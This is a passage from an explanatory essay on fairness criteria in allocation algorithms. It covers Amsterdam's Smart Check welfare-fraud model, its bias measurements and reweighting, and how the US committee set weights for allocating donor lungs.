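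In its simplest form, proportional fairness maximises the product of the groups' benefits, an idea that goes back to Nash. Bachmat and Livni Navon weight each group by its size, so that splitting a group at random into two does not change the result. In the example, proportional fairness instead gives 51 appointments to each group. The clinic finds 51 sick people in the first group and on average one in the second, for a total of about 52, slightly more than half of 102. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, for two groups of equal size, a proportionally fair allocation always keeps at least half of the possible benefit, apart from a small term for calibration errors.

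They also propose a weaker form of equal opportunity. It compares the number of sick people the clinic finds in each group with the number it could have found by giving every appointment to that group. It therefore no longer counts people the clinic could not have found. With *m* groups, this criterion keeps at least 1/*m* of the possible benefit. In the example, it also gives each group 51 appointments.

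The price is unlimited in the worst case, but the paper's simulations gave milder results. In one, 1 percent of people could get places, and about 23 in every 10,000 people had the outcome. The allocation with the highest total benefit found 1.6 people with the outcome per 10,000, proportional fairness found 1.3 and maximin found 1.1. In another simulation, with places for 15 percent of people and a different kind of information gap, maximin reduced the total benefit by only about 8 percent.

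The price of proportional fairness is bounded when benefit is counted this way, but Bachmat and Livni Navon say it could again be unlimited with other measures. Counting successful placements also leaves out things an agency may care about, such as how sick each patient is, or whether members of the second group would stop going to a clinic that never treated them. The price measures the loss from a criterion in one way, and an agency still has to decide whether to accept that loss. In the example, it might prefer to spend money on better records for the second group.

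### What the proofs establish

When base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, no system can be calibrated and also balanced for people with and without the outcome. If a vendor claims to meet all these criteria under those conditions, a buyer can know the claim is false without examining the software. The proofs do not establish which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they do not intend to recommend a way of handling the conflict, and Pleiss and colleagues advise choosing one goal but do not specify which.

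The proofs show that statistical criteria conflict, but they don't show that fairness itself is impossible. Ben Green and Lily Hu warn against drawing that conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. For example, someone who thinks a liver should go to the sickest patient may have no reason to demand all of these criteria.

A team that never discusses fairness will still tend to end up with calibration, and with unequal error rates wherever base rates differ between groups. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that, under very general conditions, a model trained only to make few errors will often be calibrated for each group.

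## Amsterdam's welfare screening model and the definition the city picked

Officials in Amsterdam did discuss fairness, and they chose a criterion before their model affected anyone. From 2019 to 2023 the city developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), software that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Smart Check allocated a burden, unlike the health-care tool described earlier, which allocated extra help. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, draws on code, documents and test results that the city handed over. Lighthouse Reports wrote a fuller account with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

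The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

### How the model screened applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass a suspicious one to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and she may wait longer for money she needs. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, told the journalists that more than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing, and that in those cases the city may have "wrongly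 harassed people."

Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

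According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a national list of government algorithms), one employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. A flag alone did not reject an application. The first employee could dismiss some wrong flags before anyone asked for a bank statement, so the number of wrong flags may overstate the number of needless investigations.

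The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy," a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the welfare population. The model therefore learned from people caseworkers had already found suspicious rather than from typical applicants.

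### The criterion and the reason for it

The officials chose equal false positive share, which requires the same share of every group to be wrongly flagged. They wanted to spread the harm of being investigated without cause evenly. They also considered equal false discovery rates, under which a flag would be wrong equally often in every group, but argued that this focused narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions and neglected the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

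This understates the importance of the false discovery rate. If flags on one group are wrong more often, investigators are intruding on its members' lives on weaker evidence, which is an objection about equal treatment as well as efficiency. But the city's choice follows from its reason, because a group can have a low false discovery rate and still suffer many needless investigations if the model flags many of its members.

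The city could have chosen equal false positive rates for the same reason, since they measure the risk of being flagged for applicants who filled in everything correctly. If one group makes errors more often than another, equal false positive shares let the model flag a larger proportion of that group's error-free applicants.

How much this matters depends on how common errors are. Suppose 5 percent of applications in one group and 10 percent in another contain errors, and the model wrongly flags 9 percent of each whole group. The false positive rates are nearly equal, at 9.5 and 10 percent. When about half the cases contain errors, as in the city's training set, the two criteria can differ considerably.

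Neither criterion limits how many people the model wrongly flags, so a city can close a gap by wrongly flagging more people in the group that had fared better. Amsterdam also aimed to conduct fewer investigations, but its fairness criterion did not require this.

### Approval from experts and opposition from recipients

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project, but the Participation Council opposed it. This advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, it wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued."

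openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists the council's objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of possible fraud. It thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities; its letter put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3 percent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

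The development team removed age and other variables that could introduce bias and took more care with personal data, but it did not stop the project. The council had changed the model's inputs but could not decide whether there should be a model at all. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because the group had "too much emotion" about the benefit system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, described a more practical test: "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

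Amsterdam's elected city council had even less influence on the design. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as which kinds of profiling are justified and what counts as bias.

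The city's audit office raised a related concern about algorithms in general. It advised the mayor and aldermen, who form the city's executive, to decide questions of algorithmic fairness themselves and to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that a system is free of bias. In October 2023, after the pilot had ended, they accepted the advice in their reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, and promised that high-risk algorithms would come to them for approval.

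### What four measures showed about the first model

The first test used applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model did badly by the city's own criterion. It was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

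Lighthouse Reports gives a more detailed comparison of how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Three of these measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants. The model flagged them more often, and it wrongly flagged a larger share of them, whether measured against everyone in the group or only those who had done nothing wrong. The false discovery rate is worse for Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. If the city had chosen that measure, it would have had to correct a bias against Dutch applicants.

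The table also implies each group's base rate, the share of applicants who warranted investigation. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share who did not. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 divided by 43.88 is about 40 percent, so about 60 percent warranted investigation. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 divided by 25.86 is about 53 percent, so about 47 percent did. The model missed about 41 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who warranted investigation and about 56 percent of the Dutch ones.

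These base rates are far too high for ordinary applications, judging by caseworkers' flags or the Participation Council's estimate. They fit the training data, more than half of which had the "investigation-worthy" label, so the figures most likely describe the training and test data. Some doubt remains because 17.68 is 29 percent more than 13.70, which is close to the 30 percent gap reported for the first test on recent applications.

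The data have other weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the journalists sent the city their tests and received totals for each group. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the later version of the model differed from those in its bias report, though they supported the same conclusions.

If the figures come from past investigations, the difference in base rates may partly reflect how caseworkers chose whom to investigate. The city found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women than men. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 50 applications in each group contain serious errors. Caseworkers send 80 Dutch and 60 non-Dutch applications for investigation, including 40 with errors from each group. Investigators then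 find errors in half of the Dutch applications and two-thirds of the non-Dutch ones they examine, although errors are equally common among all applicants in both groups.

A model trained only on those investigations would learn to associate features common among non-Dutch applicants with errors. The same process could make men look riskier if caseworkers had referred too many women with correct applications for investigation. As this explanation would predict, the first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants and men, the reverse of the caseworkers' biases. The explanation remains a conjecture, because past investigations can't show how common errors were among people who weren't investigated.

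### Changing the weights of past cases

De Koning's colleagues knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not remove the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, they gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less. Among applicants without the label, they did the opposite.

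An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose the training data contain 500 people from each group, and the designers choose weights that make the label equally common in both:

| Group and label | Cases | Weight of each case | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
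| Western, investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

The designers then retrain the model, and an error on a case weighted 1.25 counts one and a half times as much as an error on a case weighted 0.83. Before reweighting, a feature such as having several past addresses could raise the score partly because it was more common in the group with more positive labels. In the weighted data, both groups have the same share of positive labels, so the feature loses that part of its predictive value. The model does not need an applicant's nationality to score a new application.

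Reweighting of this kind equalizes base rates in the training data, but the city had chosen a different criterion. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) concludes from simulations that the technique may work well if two groups should receive positive predictions equally often and the model currently gives too many to one and too few to the other. That condition is closer to statistical parity than to equal false positive shares, so a designer who wants equal false positive shares has to check whether reweighting produces them.

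In Amsterdam's tests, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share after reweighting, and the model now looked fairer than the caseworkers. Accuracy also improved by 20 percent in internal tests. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and the bias against men remained.

Reweighting also disadvantaged full-time parents, increasing the gap between their false positive rate and the lower rate for people without children. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. *Reweighting is not Harmless* warns that parity measures and overall accuracy can hide such harms, which fall most heavily on small groups with high base rates. It advises designers to compare each group's error rates before and after reweighting, though this can reveal harm only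 to the groups they choose to compare.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, made a similar objection before the pilot. He wrote to officials that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants as a whole, but the model could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes. Dividing applicants into smaller groups would reveal more of these gaps, but it would also make each group's error rates harder to estimate.

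### The live pilot

Accounts disagree about when Smart Check began to screen real applications, but April 2023 is the best-supported date. The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's Algorithm Register, which lists September as the end date for the algorithm, and from April to August according to the city's document on openresearch.amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, and according to the Pulitzer Center story, officials set its start for March. March may have been the planned date, and June may be when the period the journalists analysed began.

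During the pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, though the city had wanted fewer investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The earlier bias also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

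Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications, because the model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases were positive. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction, and the cause remains unclear.

According to the city's more favourable summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This conflicts with the journalists' finding that the model was flagging more people with little gain in accuracy. The journalists give more detail about how the model failed, but the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications, because Smart Check had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening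 in the pilot.

A sample of 1,600 applications is small for measuring bias, which helps explain the inconclusive result. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. If the rate for women were 22 percent higher, the model would have wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, even if the model treated men and women alike. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men, a gap of at least the same relative size would arise by chance only about one time in thirty. Without the underlying counts, the 22 percent figure is weak evidence of a lasting bias against women.

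De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to test and improve it. But in late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed in April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives a later date for the end of the project, autumn 2024.

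### Whether reducing one gap must widen another

Lighthouse Reports concludes from the reweighting results that whenever groups truly differ in how many of their members warrant investigation, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another." This claim is stronger than the impossibility theorems, which show that certain criteria cannot all be met in full, but not that every step towards one criterion makes another worse.

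Narrowing the gap in false positive rates doesn't have to widen the gap in false discovery rates or in the share flagged, although the journalists write that, under their rule, it must widen at least one of them. Suppose the city cancels a random fifth of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants and changes nothing else. The share of non-Dutch applicants flagged falls from 53.0 to 42.4 percent, their false positive share from 17.7 to 14.1 percent, and their false positive rate from 43.9 to 35.1 percent. All three move closer to the Dutch figures. The false discovery rate stays at 33.3 percent because a random cut removes the same proportion of right and wrong flags. The false negative rate rises from 41 to 53 percent, closer to the Dutch figure of 56 percent.

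Three of the four gaps in the table have shrunk and the fourth is unchanged. But a gap outside the table grows. Among applicants the model doesn't flag, the share who warrant investigation rises from 52 to 55 percent for non-Dutch people, compared with 40 percent for Dutch people. The city also finds fewer errors, and cancelling flags by nationality could well be illegal, so this isn't a policy to recommend. Still, it shows that the gap in false positive rates can narrow without widening the other gaps in the table. With better information about applicants, the city might reduce several gaps at once without missing more errors.

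Some of the measures can be equal across groups at once, even when base rates differ. The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. If the model flagged 40 percent of each group and a quarter of those flags were wrong, the false positive share would be 10 percent in both. Amsterdam's criterion, the one it rejected and statistical parity would all hold. But with the base rates recovered from the table, the false positive rate would be about 25 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 19 percent for Dutch ones. A city can't equalise both the false positive share and the false positive rate unless the base rates are equal or nobody is wrongly flagged.

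The gap in false discovery rates and the gap between parents and other applicants therefore both grew because of how this model changed. It is also uncertain whether base rates differed among ordinary applicants as they did in the table. If the conjecture about past investigations is right, the true difference could be much smaller, and the criteria would conflict less in live use than in the training data.

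### Stopping the model and returning to caseworkers

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city stop using Smart Check. He argued that it inevitably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify that risk. He also questioned using AI on people as vulnerable as welfare applicants. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias."

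The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city could have hired more staff to contact residents in person. De Zwart would have preferred an algorithm that looked for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was less comfortable with ending the pilot. It meant returning to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. "It's a bit like no decision," he said. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' decisions but postponed it several times.

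Their reply shows that stopping the model did not make the process fair, but not that the model was better. The first version was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The reweighted version looked fairer in tests, but the pilot could not compare the two methods directly. Van der Vliet's opposition to the model did not depend on trusting caseworkers. When the journalists asked her about discrimination in the existing system, she said the Participation Council had always said it was there.

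The choice between software and staff remains disputed in the Netherlands. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and wants public bodies to stop using them before one is in place (Van Trigt, 2026). Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, partly agrees. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she told Cursor, her university's news site, that such systems should be possible in some cases if people "really do it right," but that this might cost so much that the money would be better spent preventing fraud. She also pointed out that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether it is justified.

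Ending the use of algorithms would not remove other sources of unequal treatment. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) reported on an internal analysis at UWV, a national benefits agency, which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had had the analysis since December 2025.

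Amsterdam planned to study bias in its own investigations. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has biases. He announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. With enough random checks, the city could estimate how often applications from each group contain errors, including applications that neither a caseworker nor a model would have flagged.

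## How the United States set the weights for allocating donor lungs

Amsterdam's officials chose a single criterion and had engineers build a model to meet it. The committee that rewrote the American rules for donor lungs broadly agreed on which factors should count, including urgency, expected survival and distance, but had to assign each a numerical weight.

The committee belongs to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules for allocating organs from deceased donors. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit, operated the network during the project. The committee gathered three sets of weights. Researchers inferred the first from the old rules, the second came from a public exercise, and the committee's members produced the third. The three sets differed widely, and the committee adopted none unchanged.

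### From ranked categories to one score

When a donor's lungs become available, a computer program ranks the patients who could take them. The first patient gets the first offer, and if her doctors decline, the offer passes to the next. Until 2023, the program sorted patients into 36 categories by age, blood type and the distance between their hospital and the donor's. Within a category, it ranked patients aged 12 or over by their lung allocation score, which ran from 0 to 100 and combined a patient's expected survival without a transplant and after one.

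Every patient in a higher category ranked above every patient in a lower one. In an example from *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021), a very sick patient with a score of 90 ranked below a patient with a score of 30 because the first patient's hospital was 251 nautical miles from the donor's, while the second patient's was just inside the 250-mile circle.

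The new system, called continuous distribution, has no categories. The program rates each patient from 0 to 100 on each attribute, multiplies the rating by the attribute's weight, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ,

where each *w* is a weight, each *r* is a rating, and the weights add up to 100 percent. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the briefing paper for the network's board, give the example of a patient with an urgency rating of 75.608. Urgency has a weight of 25 percent, so it adds 18.902 points to her score.

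The weights can decide who comes first even when nothing about the patients changes. Here are two invented patients and three attributes:

| Patient | Urgency | Survival after transplant | Proximity | Score with weights of 60, 30 and 10% | Score with weights of 30, 60 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 80 | 40 | 30 | 63 | 51 |
| Paul | 30 | 70 | 90 | 48 | 60 |

Nora is much sicker, but Paul is likely to live longer with new lungs and is closer to the donor. Nora ranks first if urgency counts twice as much as survival, and Paul does if those weights are reversed. If proximity keeps a weight of 10 percent, Paul moves ahead of Nora when the weight on urgency falls below about 41 percent.

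The rating scales matter as much as the weights. The committee chose a straight line for survival after transplant, so each extra expected day adds the same number of points. It chose a curve for urgency, with scores rising steeply for patients who have very little time left. Miller and Alcorn explain that a patient who can wait four days loses a quarter of her remaining chance each day, while one who can wait 100 days loses a hundredth. Public discussion focused on the weights, but the first serious fault in the new system was in a rating scale.

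### Weights inferred from the old rules

UNOS first wanted to know what weights the old rules implied. It hired the research institute RTI International to do a revealed preference analysis, which infers from past choices how much each consideration counted. Researchers often use this method to study the choices of consumers or patients, but here the "choices" were lists produced by a computer program.

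Stewart and colleagues analysed 6,466 lists from 2018 for adult donors, with an average of 402 patients on each. They assumed that every patient had a hidden priority score *v*, and looked for the formula for *v* that best reproduced the order of the lists. In their statistical model, the chance that a patient comes first is e<sup>*v*</sup> for that patient divided by the sum of e<sup>*v*</sup> for everyone on the list. The model then removes the first patient, applies the same expression to second place, and continues down the list. The best-fitting formula was

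*v* = 0.040 × (lung allocation score) − 0.007 × (distance in nautical miles) − 1.601 (if the patient is under 12) ± 1.008 (plus if her blood type is identical to the donor's, minus if it is not).

Rankings based on this formula were close to the real ones, with an average correlation of 0.93. In the formula, 25 points on the lung allocation score counted about as much as being 143 nautical miles closer to the donor.

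To turn the formula into weights, the researchers calculated how far each attribute could move a patient's score, from its least to its most favourable value in the data:

| Attribute | Range in the data | Largest effect on *v* | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 to 4,415 nautical miles | 30.9 | 81% |
| Lung allocation score | 0 to 96 | 3.8 | 10% |
| Blood type | identical or not | 2.0 | 5% |
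| Age | 12 or over, or under 12 | 1.6 | 4% |

The 81 percent weight on distance therefore depends on comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Most lung programmes automatically exclude offers from more than about 3,000 nautical miles away. If the farthest patient were 1,000 nautical miles away, the same formula would give distance a weight of 48 percent. At 500 nautical miles, the weight would be 32 percent, slightly less than that of the lung allocation score. Alcorn (2020), in the report on the public exercise, *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, noted that a less extreme range would bring the weight far below 81 percent, but that distance would still outweigh the other factors. By the study's coefficients, that is true only for ranges above about 550 nautical miles. The warning appeared in a footnote, and later documents often repeated the 81 percent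 figure without it.

The formula also treats the effect of distance as gradual, but under the old rules distance made no difference within a circle and overrode urgency between circles. The coefficient of 0.007 averages these two effects. Suppose two patients both have the donor's blood type. One has a lung allocation score of 50 and is 200 nautical miles away, and the other has a score of 90 and is 251 nautical miles away. The old program put the first patient ahead, but the inferred formula gives her 1.608 points and the other patient 2.851. The formula therefore reverses the old ranking in the kind of case that had prompted the reform.

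### What the old lists could and could not reveal

The analysis showed how much weight the old rules gave to distance. In UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, the policy strategist James Alcorn recalled that many people "were shocked" by it. They had known that geography mattered, but nobody had quantified it. Simulations also showed that lungs travelled farthest for the least urgent patients under the old rules, which is hard to defend.

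The lists could not show what policymakers had wanted. Policymakers had drawn a circle, and the statistical model converted it into a rate of exchange, 25 points of medical priority for 143 nautical miles, that nobody had deliberately chosen. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the value judgments they inferred may differ from the ones policymakers intended. Even a deliberate weight on distance could have had several reasons, because lungs deteriorate outside the body, flights are expensive, and travel is dangerous. One committee member said that a team from his hospital had died in a plane crash, and that he still thought about it when deciding whether to fly for an organ.

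The lists also could not show how much weight to give factors that the old rules ignored. Short patients struggle to find lungs that fit, and some patients have antibodies that would attack the tissue of most donors, but the old rules gave neither group any points. The weight inferred for age pointed in the opposite direction from later proposals, because the old rules placed children under 12 behind older patients when the donor was an adult.

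UNOS regarded the inferred formula as a possible fallback for the new rule if the transplant community could not agree on anything more ambitious. One committee member proposed keeping the existing weight on proximity and changing it in later rounds, because he was wary of making many large changes at once. Others worried that higher travel costs could force small transplant programmes to close. These are reasons to change a rule gradually, but they do not show that the old weight was fair.

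### A public exercise of eight minutes

The network gathered evidence about what the weights should be with the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a method that converts pairwise comparisons into weights. A participant sees two attributes, says which matters more, and rates the difference from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose a participant compares the three attributes from the earlier example. She says that urgency is twice as important as survival and six times as important as proximity, and that survival is three times as important as proximity. Each number in the table shows how much more important the row is than the column:

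| | Urgency | Survival | Proximity | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 60% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 30% |
| Proximity | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.38 | 10% |

One standard way to find the weights is to multiply the three numbers in each row, take the cube root, and divide the result by the total for all rows. For urgency, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 6 is 2.29, which is 60 percent of the total, 3.82. These answers are consistent, because twice three is six, but people's answers often aren't. If she had said that survival was five times as important as proximity and left her other answers alone, the method would have produced a compromise of 58 percent for urgency, 34 for survival and 8 for proximity. The weight on urgency would have fallen even though she hadn't changed her answers about it.

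The real exercise covered six attributes: urgency, survival for at least a year after transplant, being hard to match for biological reasons, being under 18, having once donated an organ, and placement efficiency, which mainly meant proximity. Participants compared all 15 pairs of attributes, as well as two kinds of efficiency. Alcorn reports that 196 people took part in 2020 and that the average participant spent eight minutes on the exercise, or about half a minute per comparison.

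Transplant hospital professionals made up 44 percent of the participants and patients 31 percent, a larger share of patients than usual in the network's consultations. The OPTN (2020) minutes for 15 October give more detail on 57 people in the patient category, which included relatives. Two-thirds had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had, and only 17 percent, about ten people, were waiting for one or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member from the area had encouraged them to take part.

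The existing lung allocation score weighted urgency and survival 67 to 33. Every group of participants gave survival more weight than that. Hospital professionals stayed closest to the existing score, at 56 to 44, while the general public nearly reversed it, at 36 to 64. However, only about ten participants, or 5 percent, were from the general public. Their answers are a reason to ask why someone might favour survival, but very weak evidence of what Americans think.

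UNOS calculated the overall result in two ways. A simple average mostly reflected the views of hospital professionals, the largest group. The other average counted each of the six groups equally, so about ten members of the public had as much influence as about 86 hospital professionals. UNOS staff told the committee that the exercise was not a formal opinion survey and that informed participation mattered more than numbers. This is a good defence of the exercise as a way to collect arguments, but a weaker one of using the averages to guide the weights, because choosing an average means deciding how much each group's views count.

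### The committee's own answers

The committee members did the same exercise. In Alcorn's table comparing the results, their weights add up to only 91 percent:

| Attribute | Community, groups counted equally | Committee, as printed | Committee, September 2020 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18% | 27% | 27.67% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 10% | 9.95% |
| Under 18 | 22% | 26% | 25.59% |
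| Hard to match | 18% | 10% | 19.7% |
| Prior living donor | 11% | 9% | 9.01% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 9% | 8.62% |
| Total | 98% | 91% | 100.54% |

The OPTN (2020) minutes for 17 September show that the committee had given 19.7 percent to patients who are hard to match. That accounts for the committee's missing points, so the 10 percent in the table is almost certainly a mistake. Elsewhere, Alcorn's report gives the committee's combined weight on the three attributes classed as equity (youth, prior donation and being hard to match) as 54 percent, which is correct only with the higher figure. Rounding could explain the two points missing from the community's column.

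UNOS staff then translated the weights into rates of exchange, which are easier to judge than percentages. The OPTN (2020) minutes for 21 October give the number of nautical miles that each of these differences was worth on longer journeys:

| Difference between two patients | Inferred from the old rules | Community | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less to live without a transplant | 1.2 | 27.2 | 47 |
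| One day more to live after a transplant | 0.6 | 29.5 | 16.9 |
| One more point on the lung allocation score | 5.7 | 184 | 243 |

One member found these figures "unsettling" and said their answers would have been different if the comparisons had included numbers. In the AHP exercise, participants had judged whether urgency was more important than efficiency without being told how much urgency or how many miles were involved. The 81 percent had a similar weakness, because a weight means little without the range it covers. UNOS had considered asking people to choose between detailed cases, but its staff thought that method worked less well with patients. Even the simpler exercise troubled some patients, who said they felt as though they were playing God.

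The committee discussed the comparisons one by one. Thirteen of 15 members preferred to give priority to children rather than to the most urgent patients. Their main argument, known as "fair innings," is that everyone should have a chance at a normal length of life, and children have lived the least so far. Some members could not see why this should put a 17-year-old ahead of a 19-year-old who was close to death.

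Ten of the 15 members wanted to remove the priority for prior living donors. These patients rarely need lungs, and one member asked why donating an organ should count for more than adopting a child or another act of altruism.

The members then repeated the exercise, but the OPTN (2020) minutes for 23 October show that the results still did not match their intentions. Some had tried to weight urgency and survival equally, and others had aimed for a ratio of 1.5 to 1, but the calculation returned 2.2 to 1. The weight on placement efficiency fell to 6 percent. Staff pointed out that such a low weight would send lungs across the country for a difference of 15 points on the lung allocation score, and one member doubted that the committee wanted that. The committee therefore treated its answers as a starting point and sent several combinations of weights for simulation.

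### Law, simulation and optimisation

Federal law determined much of what the score had to contain. The National Organ Transplant Act and a regulation known as the Final Rule require allocation policies to rank patients by medical urgency, make the best use of organs, avoid futile transplants, promote access, and place organs efficiently. They also require attention to the particular needs of children. A patient's location may count only as far as those aims require, which made it hard to defend letting a fixed distance boundary override urgency. The law gives no weights, however, so many combinations could comply with it.

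The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses transplant data for the government, simulated the effects of different weights on past patients and donors. After a first round with four widely spaced options, the committee asked for six more. All of them gave 25 percent to patient access and 15 percent to biological disadvantages. They varied the weight on efficiency and the balance between urgency and survival. These are the results for the old rules and four of the six options:

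| Weight on efficiency | Urgency to survival | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 2:1 | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| 10% | 1:1 | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| 20% | 1:1 | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| 10% | 2:1 | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |
| 20% | 2:1 | 247 | 23.9% | 245 |

Every new option had far fewer deaths on the waiting list than the old rules. With efficiency at 10 percent, weighting urgency twice as heavily as survival led to 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list than weighting the two equally, but the share of recipients who died within two years was 0.3 percentage points higher. The committee chose equal weights. Miller and Alcorn say that this option had the best combined survival before and after transplant, and also appeal to the ethical aim of getting the most use from each organ.

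By then the committee had replaced the exercise's measure, survival in the first year after a transplant, with expected survival over five years. About 90 percent of recipients live through the first year, so the one-year measure hardly distinguishes between patients. The new model correctly predicts which of two patients will live longer only about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some commenters objected to giving such an imprecise forecast as much weight as urgency. The committee answered that the one-year model was barely better, at about 61 percent, and that long-term survival was worth including.

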